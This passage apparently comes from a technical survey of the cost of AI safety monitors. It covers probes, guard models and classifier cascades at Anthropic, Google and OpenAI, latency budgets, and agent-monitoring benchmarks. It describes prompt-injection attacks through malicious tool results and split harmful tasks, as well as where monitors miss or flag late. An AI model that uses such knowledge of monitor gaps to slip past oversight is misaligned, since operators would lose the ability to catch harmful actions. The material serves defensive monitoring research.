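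Smaller monitors reduced throughput much less. Blum and colleagues tested nine applications, including a hallucination probe and several methods that modify activations, one at a time across four models and found an average throughput loss of 1.84%. Running six applications together reduced throughput by 9.7%, so operators who test each monitor alone should expect the losses to add up when they combine them.

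### Getting data out of the engine

The software that extracts activations can slow generation far more than the classifier that reads them. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, copied the activations of every layer to CPU memory while vLLM served Poisson traffic. With a plug-in called vLLM Hook, the median time per output token was five to eight times the baseline, even at one request per second. The plug-in makes the model wait for every copy and prevents vLLM from using CUDA graphs. The version described in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is newer than the one Yu and colleagues cite and may be faster.

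Yu and colleagues' own software, DMI-Lib, copies activations into a buffer on the GPU, and the CPU collects them while the model continues. It added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. The test only moved the data, so any classifier would add its own time. The results also don't show the effect on the slowest responses, because they report only medians and each run lasted 30 seconds, which gives about 30 requests at the lowest rate.

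An asynchronous copy works only while the connection between GPU and CPU can keep up with the data. In a test of prompt processing alone, Yu and colleagues recorded data at 325 points in the model, and the overhead was 575 to 726%. Skipping some requests reduced it from 692% to 56%, but a monitor that depended on this data couldn't check the skipped requests.

Attention weights are harder to extract, because FlashAttention discards them. Blum and colleagues modified it to save the weights above a threshold. On requests with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, this reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% when the server computed the weights a second time. The uncertainty heads described earlier might benefit from a similar change. However, they need the weights for particular neighbouring tokens, even when those weights are below the threshold, and the modified version doesn't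 yet support that.

### Built-in probes and separate guard models

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared built-in probes with guard models, a kind of external classifier, on 2,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their probes read the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at every layer and token, and differ in how they combine them. The simplest takes an average or maximum, the next learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the largest uses attention. The guard models screened each prompt before Llama received it.

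| Setup | Time per prompt | Added time | Prompts per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 26.4 ms | | 37.8 | 6.5 GB |
| With averaging or maximum probe | 29.7 ms | 12% | 33.7 | 6.5 GB |
| With weighting probe | 30.9 ms | 17% | 32.4 | 6.7 GB |
| With attention probe | 40.3 ms | 52% | 24.8 | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (780 million parameters) | 88.3 ms | 234% | 11.3 | 8.0 GB |
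| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 280% | 10.0 | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 366% | 8.1 | 22.8 GB |

These percentages are much higher than they would be for a complete answer, because Llama generated only one token per prompt. If it generated 200 tokens at 10 milliseconds each, the answer would take about 2 seconds. The attention probe would then add 0.7% and Llama Guard 3 would add 4.8%. Both figures cover checking only the prompt, and checking the answer as well would take more time.

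The server handled one prompt at a time, so this was not a load test. The throughput column is the inverse of the time per prompt (1,000 ÷ 26.43 = 37.84) and doesn't show what happens when the server handles several requests at once. Fixed overhead probably accounts for much of the guards' time, since ToxicChat-T5 has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 but adds almost two-thirds as much time.

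Better serving software could narrow the gap, though the difference in memory would remain. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that outputs a single token and reuses the KV cache for its instructions, which are the same in every request. These and other changes to the serving setup reduced the time per call by about 30%, and 90% of calls finished within 100 milliseconds, not counting network delay.

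The attention probe needs the most compute of the probes and was the most accurate of them. Meyoyan and Del Corro report accuracy as F1 scores, which are high only if a monitor catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. On WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, the attention probe scored 88.6% and WildGuard 88.9%. When they trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, the attention probe scored 72.9%, WildGuard 70.8% and the simplest probe only 53.3%. They didn't measure the accuracy of Llama Guard 3, the slowest guard in the timing test. They caution that probes may miss kinds of harm absent from their training data, and that a separate guard may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

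### From lost throughput to extra hardware

If a monitored server keeps a share r of its original throughput, serving the same traffic takes 1 ÷ r times as many servers. The extra hardware is therefore

1 ÷ r − 1,

which is always a larger percentage than the loss. A 10% loss requires 11% more servers, and a 50% loss requires twice as many.

A service that receives 1,120 requests per second would saturate 100 of the unmonitored servers in the GateWatch test. The table shows how many servers the same service would need with 1,000 probes that read all layers and tokens.

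| Probes | Maximum requests per second per server | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 100 |
| GateWatch | 11.0 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 10.9 | 103 |
| Neural networks | 9.1 | 124 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8.2 | 136 |

Operators run servers below their limit. At 8 requests per second each, the unmonitored service needs 140 servers. The same 140 could handle the traffic with the autoencoder probes, but p99 time per output token would almost double, and a 3% rise in traffic would saturate the service. Keeping the original safety margin means sending each server only 5.9 requests per second, which takes 191 servers, again 36% more. A strict latency limit in milliseconds could require even more, because a monitored server may be slower than an unmonitored one at the same fraction of its maximum load.

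A monitor on a separate GPU still takes up hardware, even if it adds no delay. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes an unusual setting in which the model and a Llama Guard classifier both work on encrypted text. Running the classifier on a second GPU did not delay the answer, because the verdict was ready before the model had finished its 200 tokens. But the classifier took up about 140 GiB of that GPU's memory. When the two models shared the encrypted data instead, the system needed no extra memory for it but could process only eight requests at a time instead of sixteen.

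## Figures from deployed safeguards

Companies that monitor live traffic know best how much overhead their monitors add, but they publish few figures. Most are single percentages, each with a different denominator. Anthropic has released the most detail, enough for readers to check much of its arithmetic.

### How Anthropic arrived at 23.7%

Anthropic's first system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one that checked the user's prompt and one that monitored the answer as the model generated it. Both were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reports an inference overhead of 23.7% for this system.

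Sharma and colleagues calculated this figure from the per-token prices that Anthropic charges developers for each model. They applied those prices to a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The paper doesn't give the prices, but the list prices of early 2025 almost reproduce the result. Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 and $4.

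| Step | Calculation | Price per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the prompt | 19,323 × $3 per million | 5.80 cents |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607 × $15 per million | 0.91 cents |
| Haiku checks the prompt | 19,323 × $0.80 per million, plus one output token | 1.55 cents |
| Haiku checks the answer | 607 × $0.80 per million | 0.05 cents |

The checks add 1.6 cents to an exchange that costs 6.7 cents, or 23.8%.

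Checking the prompt accounts for 97% of the added cost, and checking the answer adds 0.7% to the price of the exchange. The overhead therefore depends heavily on prompt length. At the same prices, it would be 15% for an 800-token prompt with a 200-token answer and 6.7% for a 200-token prompt with a 600-token answer.

Prices are only a rough guide to compute, because they also reflect profit margins and demand. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that the classifier reads each finished answer in one pass, although the real one scores every token during generation. If scoring each answer token were charged at Haiku's output price, the overhead would be 26.7%.

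The added cost depends on the size of the classifier. By the same calculation, an earlier prototype that guarded Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from Sonnet would add 89%. Sharma and colleagues also tested two copies of Sonnet that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, using about 240 tokens per verdict. At these prices, the two copies would cost as much as the exchange they were checking.

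### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's next design used a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. This exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It caches the earlier text to avoid processing it again.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute than the last-generation safeguard. In that comparison, the older safeguard used Haiku 3.5 to check prompts and a smaller internal model to check answers, while the exchange classifier used Haiku 3.5 for both. The paper attributes the extra compute to checking answers with the larger model.

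A 50% increase is much larger than the 2025 price calculation would predict. Let P be the cost of checking the prompt, A the cost of following the answer with Haiku, and a the cost of following it with the smaller model. If P is the same in both systems, then

P + A = 1.5 × (P + a), so A = 0.5 × P + 1.5 × a.

Monitoring an answer as the model writes it must therefore take at least half as much compute as checking the prompt, compared with 3% in the 2025 calculation. The difference may arise because checking an answer in many small batches repeats fixed work that a single pass avoids, or because caching has reduced the compute needed to check long prompts. The traffic may also have changed. Whatever the cause, the 2025 method probably understates the compute needed to monitor outputs during generation.

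### The cost of a cascade

A cascade reduces compute by running the expensive classifier on only part of the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate its cost as

total cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost,

where the escalation rate is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. They count only harmless traffic, on the assumption that harmful requests are too rare to affect the total.

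Their article also reports each monitor's compute as a percentage of the guarded model's: 0.1% for a simple probe and 2%, 9% and 25% for three smaller language models. The probe figure is illustrative, because the true value depends on details that Anthropic keeps confidential for commercial reasons. If an operator limits monitoring to 5% of the guarded model's compute, a 0.1% first-stage probe can escalate 4.9% of traffic to a second stage that uses as much compute as the guarded model, or 19.6% to one that uses 25% as much.

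*CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity tasks, reports times that directly test the formula. The times are for three cascades on one GPU, and each case was also run through the second stage alone.

| Task | Cases escalated | First stage | Second stage alone | Cascade, by the formula | Cascade, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7 of 1,000 | 61 ms | 635 ms | 65 ms | 65 ms |
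| Agent risk | 21 of 236 | 81 ms | 568 ms | 132 ms | 133 ms |
| Java code review | 89 of 251 | 111 ms | 616 ms | 329 ms | 335 ms |

The formula's estimate is within 2% of the measured average each time. The error could be larger if escalated cases took much longer to check than average ones. For language model traffic, the escalation rate should therefore be measured as a share of tokens. If 5% of exchanges go to the second stage and they are twice as long as average, that stage processes 10% of the tokens.

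### Checking Anthropic's cascades

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The second stage was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third as large and as costly. The first stage screened all traffic and escalated about 10%. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77%, the share that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore have saved little, so the first stage was the obvious one to optimize.

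The production system uses a linear probe that runs during generation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The paper treats the probe's computation as negligible, so nearly all the added computation comes from the classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic.

The paper's main comparison sets the compute of the last-generation safeguard at 100%. On that scale, the exchange classifier uses 150%, the two-stage cascade 27.8% and the production system 3.5%. These numbers agree well with the formula. If 0.433 units equal 27.8%, running the new second stage on all traffic would use 64%, and running it on 5.5% of traffic would use 3.5%, as reported.

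The paper reports that the updated second-stage classifier alone uses a third as much compute as the original exchange classifier, but going from 150% to 64% is only a 2.3-fold reduction. A threefold reduction would put the second stage at 50%, the two-stage cascade at 21.7% and the production system at 2.75%. The published totals could be right if escalated exchanges took about 27% more compute than average to check and the first stage used 43% as much compute as the second. But the paper puts that second ratio at "approximately one-third" and doesn't explain the difference.

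If the escalation rate doubled, the two-stage cascade would use 23% more compute, because most of its compute goes to screening, while the production system's compute would double. A change in what users ask about, such as more chemistry homework during exam season, could therefore have a large effect on the production system's overhead without any change in the software.

Escalation rates from test sets can be misleading for the same reason. The 100-fold saving mentioned earlier comes from an offline test that compared running the Haiku 4.5 classifier only on what a probe escalated with running it on everything. That saving implies an escalation rate of about 1%. At the 5.5% observed on live traffic, the saving is about 18-fold.

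### Converting the figures to a share of generation

The production system's 3.5% is a share of the earlier safeguard's compute, not the guarded model's. The last column below converts all four figures to shares of the guarded model's compute, assuming the earlier safeguard added 23.7%, the 2025 estimate.

| System | Guarded model | Relative to the last-generation safeguard | Relative to the guarded model, if the last generation added 23.7% |
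|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 35.6% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 6.6% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The conversion is rough because the guarded models require different amounts of compute. The published percentages don't seem to adjust for this, since the formula reproduces both cascades' overheads from the classifiers alone, even though one cascade guarded Opus 4 and the other Sonnet 4.5. The last column therefore describes all four systems as if they guarded a model like the one in the 2025 calculation.

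Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the new system's overhead as roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but the month of live data came from Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4's list price per token was five times that of Sonnet 4.5. If compute differed by the same factor and the traffic was similar, a 1% overhead on Opus 4 would be about 5% on Sonnet 4.5.

The 2025 price method gives lower estimates. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens. If exchanges were the average length in the 2025 sample, using it to check 5.5% of them would add 1.6% to the price of using Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% to the price of using Opus 4. These calculations put the overhead between 0.3% and 5%, depending on the guarded model and the method. They support "about 1%" as an order of magnitude, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to calculate it more precisely.

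None of these estimates includes the probe's effect on the serving engine. The cyber-misuse probe described earlier reduced output by 4.8% on a shared GPU, several times the reported overhead of Anthropic's whole system. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports this measurement separately from its estimate of the arithmetic. That estimate assumes that the language model classifiers the paper compares with the probe can cache and reuse 85% of their input from one check to the next. Anthropic reports no comparable throughput measurement, so its probe may slow the server by more or less than the arithmetic suggests.

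### The December 2025 shadow deployment

The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system typically scores real traffic but doesn't act on the scores. Anthropic ran the production system this way on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The rate is stronger evidence about escalation than one from a test set, because it reflects what users asked over a month.

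The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. The second stage therefore flagged about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe escalated, and it used nearly all its compute to clear the rest. A stricter escalation threshold would save much of that compute, but the probe alone would then decide more cases, and any harmful exchange it missed would never reach the second-stage classifier.

Anthropic describes the flag rate as 87% lower than that of the first system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a smaller improvement, from 0.073% of production traffic refused by the last-generation safeguard to 0.036% refused by the two-stage cascade. The production system used about an eighth of the two-stage cascade's compute but refused slightly more traffic. The systems ran on different models and probably at different times, so small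 differences between their refusal rates may have little to do with the classifiers.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes in the public version of Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which informed that deployment, tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes came close to the accuracy of a language model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost. The paper doesn't report the live system's overhead.

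They also combined a probe with a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and sends only those with middling scores to the classifier. Anthropic's production probe can clear an exchange but never classifies one as harmful by itself. Letting the probe also decide clearly harmful cases reduces escalation, although the saving is small when harmful requests are rare.

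This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth (2%) of its cost, though the error bars are wide. The paper says that the most accurate version passes 8% of prompts to Flash, and an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same version. If all prompts cost the same to check, the formula would give 8% or 3% of Flash's cost, not 2%. The 2% figure may describe a cascade with different thresholds, or the escalated prompts may be shorter than average. Length could matter a great deal, since some test prompts have fewer than 10,000 tokens and others have around a million.

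The cascade's cost is again reported relative to another classifier. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. If the Flash classifier doubled that cost, the cascade would add about 2% to it. This figure covers only prompt monitoring, because the study didn't test monitoring of outputs.

An overhead ratio also leaves out the compute used to train the monitor. Training one type of probe on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training it on short ones, partly because the saved activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of this extra compute by designing probes that learn from short prompts but also work on long ones. An operator with heavy traffic can spread the training compute over many requests, but it matters more for a monitor that needs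 frequent retraining.

### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a more compute-intensive monitor, a language model that takes a written policy as input and reasons about whether content complies with it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced open-weight models based on the same approach, reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

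If "total compute" includes the safety reasoning, the monitor added 16 ÷ 84 ≈ 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI doesn't specify which launches it means or whether the total covers only the computation needed to serve users. The 16% figure is also the top of a range. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and relatively large amounts of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

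Some of the extra computation comes from reasoning before a verdict. The copies of Sonnet that Sharma and colleagues tested wrote about 250 tokens of reasoning for each 607-token answer, so checking the answers alone increased the number of tokens generated by 41%. OpenAI accepts the extra computation because it can change a written policy faster than it can retrain a classifier. It still thinks trained classifiers may be more accurate for complex risks when tens of thousands of good labelled examples are available.

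OpenAI limits the computation used for monitoring with cascades. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select relevant content, and the Safety Reasoner reviews only that. According to *Exstill*, GPT-5's thinking models use this arrangement for biology on all their traffic, including user messages, tool calls and final outputs. A topic filter passes on harmless biology questions as well as dangerous ones, so much of the computation depends on the amount of ordinary biology traffic. Anthropic's first stage instead tries to identify attempts to misuse the model.

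The 16% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 1%. Anthropic's system covers a narrow set of weapons-related risks in text, while OpenAI's also checks generated images and video from Sora 2 at several steps during generation. A monitor that checks more kinds of content against more policies can use more compute without being less efficient.

More recent disclosures contain even fewer numbers. *Exstill* cites a 2026 OpenAI document on Astra, a newer model, which says that OpenAI monitors all public use of Astra involving tools for signs of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledges there that the monitoring takes significant compute, but *Exstill* reports no percentage from the document. Tool use can involve long sessions with many model calls, so the compute needed to monitor it could be quite different from that needed to check a single chat answer.

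### Delay, hardware and traffic

A safeguard's share of compute doesn't measure how long users wait. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a small classifier can check a prompt in parallel with the guarded model without necessarily delaying the first token. A probe can score an output while the model generates it, but a separate classifier needs at least one more forward pass after each token it checks. A two-stage system further delays the exchanges it escalates.

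Most of this delay doesn't show up in averages. In the Java test described above, the cascade reduced the average time by 46% compared with the second stage alone. The p95 latency, which 95% of cases don't exceed, fell by only 8%, from 951 to 877 milliseconds, because each escalated case went through both stages. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so any wait for the second stage would show up in p95 as well as p99. Anthropic doesn't report how long the second stage takes or whether the server holds back text until it finishes.

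An operator can't answer these questions from a shadow deployment without also recording when each verdict would have arrived. Live enforcement can introduce delays of its own. During the first public test of Anthropic's classifiers, an implementation error let the server release up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. At 30 milliseconds per token, that is almost four seconds of text, but the error would barely have changed the compute share.

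Sharma and colleagues separately tested whether their output classifier would stop harmful answers early enough. They cut each answer off at the token where the classifier would have stopped it, then had a language model judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 of about 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards. This result is for verdicts that arrive instantly, and a real delay could only add to the harmful text that appears before a flag.

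The companies also don't say which hardware they used, how many requests they batched together or how much memory the classifiers used. Since the 2025 paper, Anthropic hasn't reported the average lengths of the prompts and answers behind its estimates. Another operator could reuse the cascade formula, but would have to measure the compute used by each stage and the escalation rate on its own traffic.

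## How much overhead per-token and per-claim checks can afford

The percentage of overhead an operator accepts determines the time limit for each check. At the speeds of current commercial models, 3% overhead allows less than a millisecond per token.

### From a percentage to milliseconds

Let r be the highest acceptable overhead ratio and t the time per output token. If the model waits for each check, a check on every token may take

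r × t,

and a check on every claim of k tokens may take

k × r × t.

With r = 3%, the formulas give these limits:

| Time per output token | Check on every token | Check on every 20-token claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.6 ms | 12 ms |
| 5 ms | 0.15 ms | 3 ms |

The 5-millisecond classifier call in *Word Salad Chopper* fits only the 12-millisecond limit. Dividing the call's duration by r × t gives the shortest claim it can check without exceeding the allowed overhead, which is 9 tokens at 20 milliseconds per token and 34 at 5 milliseconds. The rule-based claims in MUCH average fewer than five tokens, so a separate call for each would exceed 3% overhead at either speed.

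The formulas are slightly too strict because they leave out the time the model spends on the prompt. If the prompt takes half a second, a 200-token answer at 20 milliseconds per token takes 4.48 seconds. A 3% overhead limit then allows 134 milliseconds of checking, rather than the 120 given by the formula.

Monitors that run one after another share the same allowance. If each monitor i takes time cᵢ after every kᵢ tokens, then m monitors fit if

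c₁ ÷ k₁ + c₂ ÷ k₂ + … + cₘ ÷ kₘ ≤ r × t.

For example, a probe might take 0.2 milliseconds on every token. A second monitor that takes 5 milliseconds and runs after every 20 tokens adds an average of 0.25 milliseconds per token, and a third that takes 20 milliseconds to check a finished 200-token answer adds 0.1. The total is 0.55 milliseconds per token. If generation takes 20 milliseconds per token, that is an overhead of 2.75%, which just fits the budget. At 5 milliseconds per token, the overhead is 11%.

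The per-claim limit can also fail on a shared server, because claims in different answers end at different steps. In a batch of 32 answers with 20-token claims, at least one claim ends in about 81% of steps. If the engine stopped the whole batch for 5 milliseconds each time, the overhead at 20 milliseconds per token would be about 20%, compared with 1.25% for a single answer. The engine can avoid most of this overhead by pausing only the answer that needs a check, or by letting generation continue during the check.

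### Inline and asynchronous checks

Every inline check delays the answer. Asynchronous checks that keep up with generation delay it only by the time the last check takes, according to the *SentGuard* formulas given earlier.

An asynchronous check must therefore take no longer than k × t, the time the model takes to generate one claim, to keep pace with generation. It must also take no longer than r × N × t, where N is the number of tokens in the answer, to keep the final delay within the limit. The table applies both conditions to a 200-token answer with ten claims, ignoring prompt processing.

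| | 20 ms per token | 5 ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 4 s | 1 s |
| Longest inline check for 3% overhead | 12 ms | 3 ms |
| Longest asynchronous check for 3% overhead | 120 ms | 30 ms |
| Final delay from 5 ms checks, inline | 50 ms (1.25%) | 50 ms (5%) |
| Final delay from 5 ms checks, asynchronous | 5 ms (0.13%) | 5 ms (0.5%) |

The asynchronous limit is ten times as long because the answer has ten claims. For an answer with one claim, the two limits are the same.

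If checking a claim takes longer than generating one, the checks fall further behind with every claim. At a generation speed of 5 milliseconds per token, checks of 150 milliseconds each would delay the last verdict by 600 milliseconds, an overhead of 60% of generation time.

The limit of 120 milliseconds per check applies only to waiting time. Ten such checks during a 4-second answer occupy the monitor's hardware for 1.2 seconds, or 30% of generation time. An operator who also wants to keep the monitor's hardware use at 3% of the model's has only 12 milliseconds per check, unless the monitor can process claims from many users in one batch.

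### Cheaper checks detect errors later

A monitor can judge a claim only once the claim is complete. "Marie Curie was born in" contains nothing to check until the next word appears. If an error is equally likely at any position in a k-token claim, the model writes another (k − 1) ÷ 2 tokens on average before the check can start. The average detection delay is therefore

(k − 1) ÷ 2 × t + c,

where c is the length of the check. Longer intervals between checks reduce the overhead but increase this delay, as the table shows for an inline check of 5 milliseconds.

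| Tokens between checks | Overhead at 20 ms per token | Overhead at 5 ms per token | Average tokens written after an error before the check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 1.25% | 5% | 9.5 |
| 60 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 29.5 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5 |

The last column probably overstates the delay for factual claims, since the doubtful name or number often comes near the end of the claim.

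A short delay may not matter to a human reader. At 20 milliseconds per token, text appears about ten times as fast as most people read, so a warning half a second late usually arrives before the reader reaches the error. A program that acts on the text immediately would act on the error before the warning arrived, unless the server held back each claim until the monitor cleared it. Holding back claims delays the first words by the time needed to generate the rest of the first claim, which is 380 milliseconds at this speed, plus the time for the check.

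### Flagging invented names and dates

Names, dates and citations are easier to check during generation than whole claims because it is clear which tokens they occupy. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call these items entities and train probes to flag invented ones as the model writes them.

To create training data, they had models write long, detailed answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. Every token received the label of the entity it belonged to. The probe reads one activation vector h per token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and calculates

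probability that the token belongs to an invented entity = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Sometimes only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, "20" may be right and "02" wrong. The later stages of training therefore require at least one token in an invented entity to score high and every token in a genuine entity to score low.

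The table gives results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the share of invented entities each method caught when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones.

| Method | ROC-AUC | Invented entities caught |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Linear probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

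Obeso and colleagues describe the probes' computational overhead as negligible but publish no timings. The operation counts support that description, since the linear probe needs about 16,000 operations per token and the model needs 140 billion. The probe's running time depends on the implementation. An isolated call like the one in *Word Salad Chopper* would take eight times the 0.6-millisecond limit, but Spanioli and David ran 1,000 single-layer probes inside vLLM and lost less than 2% of throughput.

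The more accurate version's overhead is harder to estimate because its adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's layers, change what the model writes. A penalty during training can keep this change small. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained with this penalty still reached a ROC-AUC of 0.89, and the adapted model's answers won 52.8% of comparisons with the original's. To leave the answers unchanged, an operator would have to run the adapted model alongside the original, which would roughly double the computation per token.

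Accuracy limits these probes more than time does. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an answer with 30 genuine entities would receive three false flags on average. In another test, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Meaningfully reducing false answers this way also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider the probes too unreliable for production.

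The published accuracy is also based on the highest score within each entity, so a flag on the first token may be less reliable than the table shows. The labels contain errors too. When Obeso and colleagues planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Claim checks are still needed alongside entity probes, because many false statements connect real entities incorrectly, such as by crediting one scientist with another's discovery. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. It still targets entities, on the grounds that extracting claims often has to wait for complete sentences.

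### Monitors that reread a long record

A probe processes each token once. A language model that monitors an agent may reread the whole record of messages, tool calls and results every time the agent acts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, calculate the cost of monitoring one record as

input price × tokens read + output price × samples per check × tokens written per sample,

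with the tokens added up over all checks.

One worked example is a record of 72 messages. If each message had 200 tokens, a monitor that read only the newest message at each check would read 14,400 tokens, while one that reread the whole record after each message would read 525,600, or 36.5 times as many. Doubling the length of the record would roughly quadruple the rereading total. Checking only the agent's own messages reduces that total, as does keeping a KV cache between checks.

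A monitor can take longer to write its verdict than to read the record. In most of the tests, the monitor wrote a few sentences and a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples per check. If each sample has 60 tokens, one check generates 300 tokens, more than the 200-token message it judges. Step-by-step reasoning multiplies the number of generated tokens by 10 to 100.

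The benchmark shows how well this extra computation can detect harm. It contains about 6,200 records, most of them simulated. In some, a user splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. In others, the agent follows malicious instructions in a tool result, such as an email. The table shows how many harmful records Gemma 4 26B caught while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. A flag is "in time" if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

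| What the monitor reads | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: in time | Malicious tool results: caught | Malicious tool results: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole record so far | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a first call extracts from the record | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the whole record catches 16 to 18 percentage points more attacks. Extracting quotes first requires two calls per check and improves only the timing on split tasks. The "in time" figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same records they used to measure the results. Choosing them on separate records lowered Gemma's timing results for split tasks by about 12 points on average.

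Most badly timed flags on split tasks came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful, so checking more often wouldn't have helped. Infrequent checks are more likely to miss the period for a timely flag on malicious tool results, because its median length is only two messages, compared with ten for split tasks. A monitor that ran after every fifth message would always check at least once in a ten-message period, but would have only a 40% chance of checking during a two-message period.

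### Faster generation leaves less time

Many commercial models generate 50 to 60 tokens per second at standard speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 62.2 tokens per second for a model released in September 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

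The table shows what a 3% overhead allows at each speed. For comparison, it includes the two MLPerf limits described earlier, which MLCommons also applies to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| | Time per output token | Check on every token | Check on every 20-token claim | Shortest claim for a 5 ms call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf server limit | 80 ms | 2.4 ms | 48 ms | 3 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 18.9 ms | 0.57 ms | 11.4 ms | 9 tokens |
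| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.1 ms | 0.48 ms | 9.6 ms | 11 tokens |
| MLPerf interactive limit | 15 ms | 0.45 ms | 9 ms | 12 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5, fast | 7.6 ms | 0.23 ms | 4.5 ms | 22 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 1.3 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.8 ms | 125 tokens |

At the Ultrafast speed, a check on every token can take at most 40 microseconds. Launching a single GPU kernel took 30 microseconds in the Qwen tests described earlier. Launch times may differ on the Cerebras chips that Ultrafast runs on, but an inline monitor would probably still have to be part of the model's own computation.

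A fixed latency limit can allow less time for checks than a percentage budget does. If a server's p99 time per output token is already 14.8 milliseconds and the limit is 15, an inline check on every token can add only 0.2 milliseconds, although a 3% budget would allow 0.44. To fit a longer check, the operator would have to run smaller batches, which lowers throughput.

Some fast systems leave more time for checks than their time per token suggests. The interactive DeepSeek-R1 test allows speculative decoding, in which a small add-on drafts the next three tokens and the model verifies them in one forward pass. Suppose a pass takes 45 milliseconds and yields three tokens on average. The time per output token is 15 milliseconds, but a probe that runs once per pass may take 1.35 milliseconds instead of 0.45. The probe must score all the drafted tokens and discard the scores of any that the model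 rejects.

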